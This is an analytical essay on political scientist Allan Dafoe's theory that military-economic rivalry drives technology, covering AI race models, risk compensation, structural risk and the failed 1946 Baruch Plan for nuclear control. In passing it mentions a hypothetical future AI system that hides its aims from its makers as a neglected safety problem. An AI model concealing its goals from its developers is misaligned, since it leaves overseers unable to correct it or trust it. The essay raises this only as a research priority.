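# Allan Dafoe on AI arms races and international competition

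## Who is Allan Dafoe, and why does he think rivalry drives technology?

Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who studies how states and companies compete for powerful technology, especially artificial intelligence. He first studied technological determinism, the view that technology develops and shapes society in ways that people's choices do little to change. He then studied war and peace among the strongest states, both for his doctorate and, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*, as a professor at Yale. At Oxford he founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), now an independent non-profit. He also helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation, which promotes research on making AI better at solving problems of cooperation.

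Around 2021 he left GovAI for Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, so he works for a company in the race he studies. GovAI's *Team* page lists his current title as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance. He gives the fullest account of his ideas in a long interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, recorded in late 2024 and released in February 2025. He explains his theory of technology in the first part of the interview. After that part, the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that Dafoe had so far been speaking in a personal capacity and would now answer as a DeepMind employee.

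The theory that rivals have little choice but to follow one another is convenient for a company in an AI race. Dafoe held this view long before he worked for such a company, and set it out in a master's thesis at Cornell and then in a 2015 paper. He published his main application of it to AI in 2022, when he already worked for one.

### Races and great powers

An AI race is a contest in which states or companies gain by developing or deploying AI before their rivals. Among these contestants, Dafoe worries most about the great powers. In *AI Governance*, his chapter for a 2022 Oxford handbook, he defines these as the states that can exert influence on a global scale. For AI, that mainly means the United States and China.

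Journalists and officials often say "arms race" instead. In the same chapter, Dafoe grants that the phrase is partly apt because investment is growing fast, governments see large geopolitical stakes, and the technology has military uses. But he thinks the word "arms" is mostly misleading, since states are competing far more over chip supply chains, industry, scientific capability and prestige than over weapons.

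Four years earlier, in the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he had given another reason for caution, which was that talk of an arms race can help to start one. A government that sees no strategic value in AI must still worry if it thinks a rival sees some. His example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. News media and national-security thinkers seized on it, but Putin had said it off the cuff while giving Russian students feedback on their science projects. He had also said that Russia would share its AI with the world because a race would be dangerous.

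### Why people's choices do not add up to history

As an undergraduate, Dafoe wanted to know how anyone could steer history for the better, and he came to doubt that history is the sum of what everybody tries to do. When someone pushes in one direction, the system may push back, sometimes weakly and sometimes with equal force. Some large patterns seem almost unaffected by people's efforts. After the Second World War, Germany and Japan both rebounded within a decade and returned to their earlier path of growth. The number of transistors on a chip has risen so regularly that engineers could predict it years ahead.

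In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe argued that some long trends did not serve the people who lived through them. Farming, for example, spread even though it brought inequality and warfare and probably left the median person less healthy. This was his answer to the possible objection that people wanted growth and faster computers and got them.

An older generation of writers explained such trends by treating technology as a force in its own right. Langdon Winner wrote of autonomous technology and Lewis Mumford of "the Machine", while Jacques Ellul used *la technique* for the takeover of life by whatever works best. The social constructivists who followed were sociologists and historians who studied inventions up close. They found people with interests and ideas arguing over rival designs, unable to know in advance what a bicycle or an aeroplane would look like, and saw no autonomous force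 at work. Dafoe began his graduate studies at Cornell, in one of this school's leading departments. He was told there that technological determinism was a straw man, a label that critics pinned on others.

Dafoe opens his 2015 paper by asking who, if anyone, controls technological change. He treats determinism as a group of related claims worth distinguishing, and argues that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending on the scale they study. Scholars who follow a few engineers over a few years tend to find choice and accident, while those who compare civilisations over centuries tend to find regularities.

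Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Dafoe compared the study of history to an imaginary science of waves. One group of scientists studies how wind ruffles the water, and another studies the waves made by throwing stones into it. A third scientist, whom both groups consider a crank, has travelled the world and noticed that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The others would be right to ask for a mechanism, but wrong to dismiss the pattern just because nobody can yet say how the Moon pulls on the sea. For history, Dafoe proposes that the mechanism is military-economic competition, meaning rivalry for security and resources.

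### How competition selects

In Dafoe's argument, a new technology at first only widens the range of things a society can do. Many groups may ignore it or put it to some harmless use. Then one group uses it to gain an advantage, such as cheaper goods or better weapons. That group now has more resources than its neighbours and can put pressure on them, in the market or on the battlefield. The neighbours must adopt the technology too or lose resources to that group. After enough rounds of this competition, most of the surviving societies have adopted the technology, whether or not anyone liked the result.

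Opponents of determinism used to say that technology doesn't force anyone to do anything but merely opens a door. Dafoe disagreed, telling 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

This leaves a good deal of freedom at the small scale, and he describes the limits on it as layers of selection. The lowest layer is individual psychology and local circumstance, where two people who want to build something can build it. The next layer is culture. If the two want to spread a new kind of art everywhere, they will need money, and they will need other groups not to oppose them too strongly. Economic and military competition form the layer above that, since any way of life needs resources and has to survive its neighbours. In his thesis, Dafoe put the environment at the top, because a civilisation can win its wars, dominate its markets and still exhaust the surroundings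 it depends on. The higher layers may act rarely. Decades or even centuries can pass before a neighbour attacks, but over a long enough period an attack comes, and it limits which ways of life can last.

The theory does not depend on constant war, because people look ahead. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel, a small model of the conditions it will meet, rather than building plane after plane and crashing each one. Dafoe borrows the term "vicarious selection" for this, and thinks societies do the same with their rivals. A government imagines a war it might lose and reforms before the war starts. The Putin episode shows how little it takes to set off such a response.

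Vicarious selection makes the theory more plausible but much harder to test. Once a society has internalised the threat, an observer sees only ministers who believe in modernisation or national greatness, and could just as well attribute their reforms to that ideology. Dafoe concedes this problem. The theory also risks being circular. If surviving societies count as the well-adapted ones, and any reform counts as a response to a threat someone imagined, no historical evidence could contradict it. To test the theory, he needed a case in which a society had clearly acted against competitive pressure.

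### Japan under the Tokugawa and the Meiji

Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in the 1540s, during a long civil war, and the warlords quickly adopted them. By the end of the century, two warlords had united most of the country. A third, Tokugawa Ieyasu, defeated his remaining rivals in 1600 and became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603. His family kept the title until 1868, as Merchants and Mechanics' *The Transformation of Japan after the Meiji Restoration* (2017) recounts.

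The Tokugawa built a feudal order with the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, at its head, and they wanted little to do with the outside world. They gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make firearms. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that Japan "lost the technology", which is too strong, since smiths still made some matchlocks under licence and local lords kept old ones in store. But Japanese gunnery did not advance for about two centuries, while European gunnery kept improving.

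The Japanese knew something was changing, because they could see European ships and European meddling in China. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with orders to open Japan to trade. His steamships gave off black smoke and moved upwind without sails. In Dafoe's telling, Perry showed what his cannon could do to the shore and handed over white flags so the Japanese could signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He said he would return in a year to finish the negotiations, and when the Japanese asked whether he would bring his ships again, he said he would bring more.

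For the next fifteen years, rival groups fought over how to respond, until the Meiji Restoration of 1868 abolished the shogunate in the name of the emperor and committed the country to catching up. The new government sent people abroad to gather every book they could find on the industrial arts. It conscripted soldiers from across the country, trained them in Western methods, and began revising the unequal treaties that foreigners had imposed. Japan defeated Russia in 1905, and in the Second World War it fought the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

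Dafoe thinks the Japanese, or at least their rulers, really did choose another path, but that the choice lasted only until the West decided to end it. Wiblin added that Japan is an island and hard to invade, and that it would have felt the pressure far sooner on the steppes of Asia.

Dafoe takes a gentler example of the same pressure from Thomas Hughes, a historian of energy systems. Britain first had many small local power stations, which Hughes thought suited a country that liked local democratic control. When the strain of war made the costs of this arrangement excessive, Britain moved to a national grid. Dafoe placed the change in the Second World War, but in 1926 Parliament had already created the board that built the grid, and the relevant war was the First. A more serious weakness in the example is that Britain might well have joined up its power stations without a rival, because large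 systems were cheaper.

### The charge that inevitability is an excuse

Constructivists object to technological determinism on moral as well as historical grounds. They argue that calling a technology inevitable lets its builders escape responsibility and stops everyone else from asking whether to have it or in what form. Dotson (2015) says that determinism's antidemocratic slant is well recognised among scholars, and cites Dafoe's paper among the few recent works on how people come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable. Dafoe acknowledges that critics now make the same objection to talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI better than humans at most tasks. In their view, treating AGI's arrival and properties as settled leaves citizens with nothing to decide.

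He replied, in the 80,000 Hours interview, that a naive picture of what is possible does not help reformers. He said people who want to shape history should work where they can have a lasting effect and avoid areas where structural forces will undo their efforts.

His example comes from AI safety. Researchers who worried about AGI helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Without their work, Dafoe suggests, companies might have developed something similar perhaps two years later, because an assistant that ignores its user is a bad product. An extra hour of work is worth more on problems that nobody has a commercial reason to solve in time, such as a future system that hides its aims from its makers. He compares such work to inventing the seatbelt before the car. He is less hopeful about steering technology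 as a whole toward a better path. That requires spotting two workable routes when few investors can spot one, and then foreseeing where each will lead.

This is sound advice, but it answers only half of the objection. Dafoe himself said in 2018 that believing others are racing can be enough to start a race. Telling governments that rivalry leaves them no choice therefore helps narrow their choices. The constructivists are right to ask who is saying this and what they stand to gain.

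### How far the theory reaches

Dafoe chose Japan because it was a clear case, but one clear case cannot establish a general law. He says most cases are less clear, since societies copy those they admire and tend to admire the rich and powerful. Japan shows that the mechanism can operate, but not how often a society rejects a useful technology without suffering for it.

Japan's history is still better evidence than Perry's ships alone, because rivalry there went away and came back. Guns spread fast while the warlords were fighting one another and declined once a single family ruled them all. When a foreign rival appeared, the country rearmed. Adoption followed competition each time, within one country and one culture.

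The Qing empire faced the same Western powers as Japan in the same decades. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (2025), which compares the two states, points out that China started out large, populous and wealthy. Its reformers of the 1860s and early 1870s wanted Western techniques on a Chinese foundation, and their reforms were fundamentally conservative. China then lost territory and wars, including one with Japan in 1894–95. This fits the theory that a society adopts or loses, but the theory can't be used to predict which a society will do. Historians usually explain the difference by how eager each country's leaders were to imitate the West. Constructivists likewise emphasize leaders' ideas and decisions. The Meiji reformers also adopted Western dress and hairstyles, which military competition did not require.

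From the first Tokugawa shogun to Perry's arrival, 250 years passed, about as long as the United States has existed. A theory that allows an exception that long can help predict where things are heading, but not when they will get there. For anyone living in Edo in 1700, the choice against guns was real. It depended on the protection of an ocean and on a government strong enough to stop its own subjects from competing. Neither condition holds between Washington and Beijing, so the case offers little support for a great power that would like to abstain alone. It offers more support for the idea that restraint can last once something has brought the rivalry under control.

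Military selection has also weakened since Perry's day. Wiblin asked whether Britain, with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, really designs its cities or housing policy with invasion in mind. Dafoe granted that military competition has declined a lot and that the world now shares much more of a common culture, but he maintained that a warning about falling behind an adversary can still drive reform in almost any country. That is surely true, but it makes the theory depend on fear of conquest rather than conquest itself, and that fear can be mistaken. With only two leading contestants, competition also has no large population of societies to select from, and the two governments are watching each other and can at least talk.

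According to the theory, great powers will find it very hard to forgo AI if it gives them a large military or economic advantage. Dafoe argues in the handbook chapter that it will give them one. He classes AI with steam power and electricity as a general purpose technology, which feeds into many kinds of production and leads to further inventions. He adds that countries have nearly always needed the mature form of such strategic technologies to be great powers.

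He also concludes that rivals come under pressure to give up things people care about, such as safety, privacy and equality, whenever keeping them slightly reduces competitive performance. He calls this value erosion. He cites the talking points that Mark Zuckerberg prepared for an appearance before Congress, which included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

The usual objection is that two centuries of competition have left people richer and freer. Dafoe answers that this may have been a kind of luck. Industrial machinery made human labour more productive, and states grew strong by having educated, free and supportive citizens. If AI replaces labour more than it assists it, and governments come to need their citizens less, the same competition could leave people poorer and less free. He presents this as a possibility that needs much more study, and the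 history he relies on doesn't support a stronger claim.

The theory also leaves open what sort of AI gets built. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that AGI is a vast set of possible systems and that it matters which of them comes first. He leans towards seeing the timing as inevitable. Some of the key ideas behind neural networks existed long before computing was cheap enough for them to matter, and once it was, any doctoral student could have stumbled on them. Rivalry may explain why somebody builds a powerful system around a certain date, but working out how much safety the builders give up on the way takes a model of the race itself.

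Dafoe's career choice relies on his view that individuals matter in the moment, even though structure prevails over centuries. He told 80,000 Hours that he joined DeepMind because, in crises, a great deal depends on the ideas and character of the few people in the room. He had already advised its founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg informally, and he praised both men for their wisdom and concern for safety. He may be right about them, but he was describing the people he works for, and nothing in his theory makes it likely that competition will put careful people in charge.

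## When does a race lead rivals to cut corners on safety?

In *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, a 2018 guide to open questions in the field, Dafoe argued that when there are large gains from being ahead, each competitor has a strong reason to trade safety for a better chance of leading. He thought safe AI might depend almost entirely on developers being very careful before they deploy powerful systems, and he expected a race to push them towards "a sub-optimal level of caution."

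In this account, two governments that are not reckless by nature might both prefer another year of testing and still skip it, because neither can be sure that the other will wait. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris the same year, Dafoe repeated a warning from DeepMind's Demis Hassabis about a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety. He thought the wording described the problem without frightening other countries' security officials.

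In the agenda, Dafoe found it plausible that a race becomes more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, but he left open whether this was robust. The answer matters for policy because a leader should arguably stop its discoveries from spreading if close races are more dangerous, whereas secrecy could make matters worse if they are not. Four years later, he and two co-authors tried to answer the question.

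### A model of the decision to deploy

In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states racing for a technology that could harm them both. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. Each state can see the other's level. Each then decides whether to wait or deploy and, if it deploys, how capable a version to use.

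More capable versions of the technology are more likely to win the race. They are also more likely to cause a disaster, because a state working at the limit of its knowledge has had less time to test what it is using. A state that uses a version below that limit runs a smaller risk. This safety-performance tradeoff disappears only at the top level, where a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger. A state therefore benefits from waiting until it reaches that level, unless its rival gets there first.

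The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −e, where e stands for enmity, or how bad it is for one side if the other wins. A disaster gives both sides −1. Enmity lies between 0 and 1, so at 0.3, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster. Stafford and colleagues expect that Britain would not take risks to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might. Because e is always below 1, the model covers only rivals who would rather lose than share in a disaster.

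The laggard's reasoning is easier to follow in a one-move version, which is not in the paper and is much simpler than the paper's model. Suppose the laggard is certain to lose the race if it waits. Losing does harm e, on a scale where winning is 0 and disaster is 1. If the laggard deploys now, there is a chance d of disaster and a chance s that nothing happens, in which case it loses anyway. Otherwise it wins. The expected harm from deploying is d + s·e, so the laggard gambles if d + s·e < e. In the table, s is 0.5.

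| Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster if it deploys (d) | Cost of waiting | Average cost of deploying | Laggard's choice | Resulting risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Waits | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | Deploys | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Deploys | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Deploys | 10% |

At the lower level of enmity, halving the danger of the technology raises the risk of disaster from zero to 10%, because the trailing rival, which had been holding back, now finds the gamble worthwhile. At the higher level, that rival would have gambled anyway, so the same improvement halves the risk.

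### When safer technology makes a race riskier

Economists call this risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a technology has become safer. In the full model, it affects both states and can happen in steps.

Stafford and colleagues give the example of a race in which one state is a level ahead and enmity is 0.3. They vary the chance that a state causes a disaster when it deploys the most capable version it can. When that chance is above about 20%, there is a stable outcome in which neither state deploys while one is ahead, and both use a safer, less capable version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but the leader deploys a less capable version, and both use their most capable one if they draw level. Below about 17%, both deploy the most capable version they have at every stage. Lowering the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore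 move the race from its most cautious pattern to its most reckless. Further improvements do reduce the overall risk, because the states can't become any less cautious.

In the one-move version, the laggard's limit is 15% for the same enmity, which is close to 17%. The authors chose the settings for illustration, including a 25% chance of moving up a level each period, and have no data on real races to check them against, so neither figure is an estimate about AI. The pattern itself is better supported. They prove that it can occur when the two states are level, and they find it computationally over a wide range of settings when one is ahead.

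In the authors' results, lower enmity never raises the overall risk of disaster and often reduces it. At an enmity of 0.6, the peak risk is higher than at 0.3, and the technology has to be more dangerous before the states hold back. But the game can have several stable outcomes, and the authors report the one with the least risk, so real rivals who fail to coordinate on it could do worse.

Autonomous weapons are a possible example. Major militaries have held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons, partly because they fear a mistake could kill civilians or escalate a crisis. If engineers made the weapons somewhat more reliable, governments might field them even though serious dangers remained. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a small safety advance until they can offer a large one, or work on making a less powerful system safe so that states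 choose it over a more powerful one.

They don't conclude that safety research is harmful, and in their model it helps when the rivals are bitter. Their advice would also be hard to follow, because a researcher would need to know how close a foreign government was to deploying and how much safer the technology had to become before the risk started to fall. Anyone who guessed wrong would have withheld a useful discovery from a government that was about to deploy anyway.

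### Is a close race more dangerous?

The answer to the question Dafoe asked in 2018 depends on enmity and on how well the laggard's inferior technology works. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is unlikely to win with its current technology, the laggard waits. In those cases, a race with a clear leader is safer, and the risk rises if the laggard catches up.

A hostile laggard with a decent chance of winning behaves differently, because it will deploy at the limit of its knowledge. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating. If the laggard caught up, the risk would fall, because it could get the same performance from a version it understood better. In one of the paper's illustrations, the chance of disaster is 11% at the limit of a state's knowledge and 1% a step below it. Until the laggard catches up, the leader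 may hurry too, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

In the one-move version, the condition for gambling can be written as e(1 − s) > d, where e(1 − s) is enmity multiplied by the chance that deploying settles the race. In the full model, the authors prove that, for a suitable range of settings, the same product determines which kind of race is more dangerous. When the product is lowest, neither state deploys before it has mastered the technology, so there is no risk. The close race is riskier at intermediate values, and the race with a laggard is riskier at high values.

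This result also holds when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. States accept this kind of risk too. As the United States rushed to modernise its aircraft during the Second World War, accidents on American soil killed over 15,000 people. With three racers and intermediate enmity, the safest arrangement can be two leaders and one laggard.

A great power that tries to keep a hostile rival slightly behind may therefore be creating the most dangerous situation in the model. The authors want to understand how policies such as the 2022 US limits on chip exports to China affect security. By their reasoning, controls that slowed China but left it able to compete could raise the risk if enmity were high enough. The model implies that outside countries might make the world safer by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. The authors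 caution against that reading and think it may be better to reduce enmity.

That caution is justified, because the model omits much of what racing usually involves. In the model, knowledge grows at a fixed speed, so neither state can get ahead by hiring more researchers or buying more chips, and the only way to race is to deploy early. Stafford and colleagues argue that the cost of research will rarely drive a state to take desperate risks, since the state could usually invest in some other source of strength. But AI developers compete heavily on spending, and a laggard that could catch up by spending more might have less reason to take risks.

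### What rivals know about each other

The two states in this model always know who is ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object that this is unlikely in real races, given the secrecy of the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme. Mistaken beliefs about a rival's progress can matter a great deal. In 1947 Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein, who had encouraged the American bomb project, as saying he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

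In their own model, each state starts with some research capability, and whatever it puts into safety reduces its performance by the same amount. The state with the higher performance is more likely to win, though a weaker one can win by luck. They use "decisiveness" to mean how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. They then compare races in which states know neither side's capability, only their own, or both.

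When states learn each other's capabilities, those that find they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close cut safety drastically to win. On balance, the race is safer when capabilities are public than when they are private, unless decisiveness is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is the next version of an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works. AI has involved both, but training a larger model by a known method is closer to the first, so publishing who is ahead could be risky in that case.

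In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, close rivals are the ones who cut safety, whereas Dafoe and his co-authors find that a hostile laggard can be worse. The results differ because states win differently in the two models. In the first, the chance of winning depends on the gap in performance, and a small sacrifice of safety makes the most difference when the gap is narrow. In the second, a laggard's attempt can succeed however advanced its rival is. Which model fits AI depends on whether a country could gain a decisive advantage by deploying a second-best system first. Nobody has shown that it could, and the answer may differ between, say, a cyberattack and a long economic contest.

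In his 2022 handbook chapter, Dafoe made a cruder estimate of how far rivals would go, using a standard game in which two players keep raising the risk until one gives up. Under typical assumptions, each player loses on average a third of what the prize is worth. If leaders valued winning the AI race as highly as avoiding nuclear war, they might rationally accept a roughly one-in-three chance of nuclear war.

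He thought real leaders could do worse, because they would be playing the game for the first time and might be overconfident or care more about honour than the material stakes. They might also disagree about how dangerous AI is, with each side believing itself careful and the other reckless, and take still more risk in response. Neither formal model includes this kind of disagreement, which seems at least as likely as not knowing who is ahead.

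### What companies do without being asked

Companies have a reason for caution that rival armies lack, because customers avoid products that don't work. When safety helps sell a product, as with the training on human feedback that Dafoe discussed with 80,000 Hours, companies don't have to choose between safety and sales. He expects them to neglect work on dangers that don't yet trouble customers.

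Commercial pressure can also work against safety today. Dafoe's handbook chapter gave two fatal examples. Boeing developed the 737 MAX airliner in response to a new Airbus model, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Uber was trying to catch up in self-driving cars when one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Both companies suffered heavy penalties, and Dafoe also cited a more favourable assessment of aviation's safety institutions. Such penalties can lead an industry to avoid crashes, but because they come after the accident, they are much less use against a disaster it could not recover from.

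Risk compensation further complicates Dafoe's argument. Customers pay for the safety work that makes a system fit to sell, and a company that has done this work will sell the system more widely, which also spreads the dangers the work did not address. The work can still be worth doing, but a company's spending on safety is a poor measure of how much risk it is taking. Dafoe's claim that companies would do much of this work anyway also suits his employer, although he uses it to direct researchers towards what companies neglect.

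Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, are less reassuring about commercial incentives. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds, in which the experts could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. One of the 24 risks in the survey was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and release unsafe systems as a result. Assuming no new efforts to reduce AI risks, the experts who rated it put the chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 16.6% on average. Its average severity rating was level with those for dangerous AI capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks.

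These figures are the experts' beliefs, and the bar for a catastrophe was fairly low. An outcome counted if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or very grave damage to something like democracy. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular choices. The survey is good evidence that specialists take racing seriously, but it doesn't show how often racing leads to disaster.

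When the experts assumed that governments and companies would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks, their estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 7%, while five other risks stayed above 10%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those efforts vague, so different experts may have imagined different policies. The researchers also warn that developers have reasons not to make such efforts. A company that restricts a dangerous capability, or spends heavily to protect its models from theft, bears the cost itself while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. Dafoe identified the same gap between private cost and public benefit, but here it applies to precautions needed today as well as to problems with future systems.

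### The objection that there is no race

Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), dispute the assumption that there is something to win. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, they argue that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing, and that no lead lasts long enough to be worth great risks. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining its method, but competitors could see that the method worked, so they knew where to direct their efforts. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model as well.

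They also think that talk of a race is itself harmful, because it gives governments a reason to drop ordinary regulation and companies an excuse to neglect safety. They quote Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, who ordered the military to adopt AI quickly and said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". On this point they agree with Dafoe, who warned in 2018 that talk of a race can start one.

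They are right that leads in AI have been short, but a race in Dafoe's sense requires only large gains from being ahead, not a finish line. The model he worked on does have a finish line, though Stafford and colleagues say the prize could be a short-term advantage if it mattered enough. The objection mainly challenges the value of e. If losing the lead does a country little harm, it has little reason to cut corners, and a government would be safer to compete with if it came to believe this. For now, American officials speak as if the harm would be enormous. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President Vance's fear that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

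Short leads can be dangerous too. Stafford and colleagues point out that a state with a temporary advantage has an incentive to use it before it disappears. If knowledge leaks, a laggard that had no hope of winning may also gain enough of a chance to gamble.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a lead might last if AI systems became good enough at AI research to improve themselves and the gains compounded. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. But a government that saw even a modest chance that they were wrong would still have a reason to race.

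## What lessons does Dafoe draw from the nuclear era?

Rival governments can drift into a disaster none of them wants, even when all their machines work. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called this structural risk, meaning danger that comes from people's incentives and the setting in which they use a technology. At the time, most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone behaves unethically, and accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend. Analysts who think this way look for a person to stop or a machine to fix. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked whether the danger would remain if that person behaved better. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

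They applied this to Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision, but investigators found that it had detected the pedestrian early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking under pressures that better cameras would not have removed: they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

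### Railways and the Cuban Missile Crisis

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the First World War. European armies planned to travel by rail on interlocking timetables, so they had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that, according to a number of historians, whoever mobilised first had a great advantage and could not easily stop once the trains were moving. A government that wanted peace therefore had a reason to mobilise on a rumour, because it might lose the war if it waited to check. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered in 1914.

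Dafoe's other example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles. Rivalry led both sides to risk a nuclear war, even though the weapons had no design fault and the leaders were legitimate and acting for their countries.

Dafoe thinks that such gambles during the Cold War arguably did more expected harm to humanity than the world wars did. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. The two world wars killed very roughly 100 million people, so a one-in-five chance of a war that killed 500 million would equal them in expected deaths, though nobody knows what the real chance was.

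The Cuban missile crisis is a less clear-cut example than Dafoe suggests. He and Zwetsloot assume that, in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. But in 1962 a great deal depended on President Kennedy, who rejected his generals' advice to bomb the missile sites. Rivalry explains why he faced that choice, but it doesn't explain his decision. Dafoe himself joined DeepMind because he believes that the outcome of a crisis depends on the few people in the room.

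Testing a single AI model would not reveal this kind of danger. Dafoe's team at DeepMind tests models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and tries to find the most that one model can do. An engineer testing a locomotive in 1910 could have learned its speed and load, but nothing about the mobilisation plans in Berlin and St Petersburg. Similarly, a test may show that a model can break into a network, but not whether two governments with such models will each feel they must strike first.

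Dafoe concludes that governments must deal with structural risks, and must do so together when the risks cross borders. He was speaking as a DeepMind employee, and the conclusion is convenient for a company. It is correct but incomplete, because a company that releases a more capable model also changes its rivals' incentives, and it can take that into account without waiting for a government.

### Could AI expose missile submarines?

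Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, the weapons a country could still fire after a surprise attack. As long as these are secure, neither side gains by attacking first. The most secure are missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, because they are hard to find. In 2018 Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that AI might make most of these missiles visible, even if the technology stopped improving. Governments would only need to collect more data from satellites, underwater sensors and submersibles, and have software search it. Hypersonic missiles would add to the danger by leaving less time to decide whether to retaliate.

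Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that a government afraid of losing its deterrent might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. AI would then have made war more likely, though the fighting might not involve AI. They added that it remained to be seen how plausible this was.

An attacker would have to find nearly every submarine at once. Suppose a country has ten at sea, and its rival has a 90% chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The chance of locating all ten is only about 35%, and a single survivor could destroy many cities. The United States and Britain are building new missile submarines that they plan to use for decades, so they evidently expect to keep them hidden. But a government that wrongly believed its submarines were visible might prepare to launch its missiles sooner, and its rival could hardly correct the mistake without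 revealing what it can detect.

### The American offer to give up the bomb

Dafoe's fullest study of the nuclear era, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), examines an attempt to prevent an arms race. It covers the years when the United States alone had the atomic bomb and officially proposed to give it up.

Scientists were among the first to propose international control of nuclear weapons. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and negotiate controls. Roosevelt was unmoved, and Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime. After Hiroshima, scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned for international control, and a public that had just lived through a catastrophic war was ready to listen. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission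 on the issue.

The State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official there, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, to prepare an American position. Their consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed that a UN agency own the world's uranium and other bomb materials and run every mine and plant that could help make a weapon. Countries could still have nuclear power stations, using fuel from the agency. The agency would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would start far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of a staged process. According to a history article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants relied on openness and Soviet cooperation more than on immediate punishment.

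President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and rewrote the plan. He left mining and refining to private companies and made a survey of Soviet resources the first step. He also demanded swift punishment for violators, possibly by atomic attack, and wanted to stop any country from using its Security Council veto to block that punishment. Williams (2005) recounts that he told the UN commission on 14 June 1946, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead."

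Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, that each country punish its own violators, and that the veto stay. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

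### Why the two sides failed to agree

Any plan had to proceed in stages, and each possible order favoured one side. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining cards were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking the Soviets to disclose both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and made more. If the Americans then walked away, they would have given up little and learned a great deal. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto.

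Inspection posed a similar problem, because inspectors who saw enough to reassure Washington would also have learned where to aim an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

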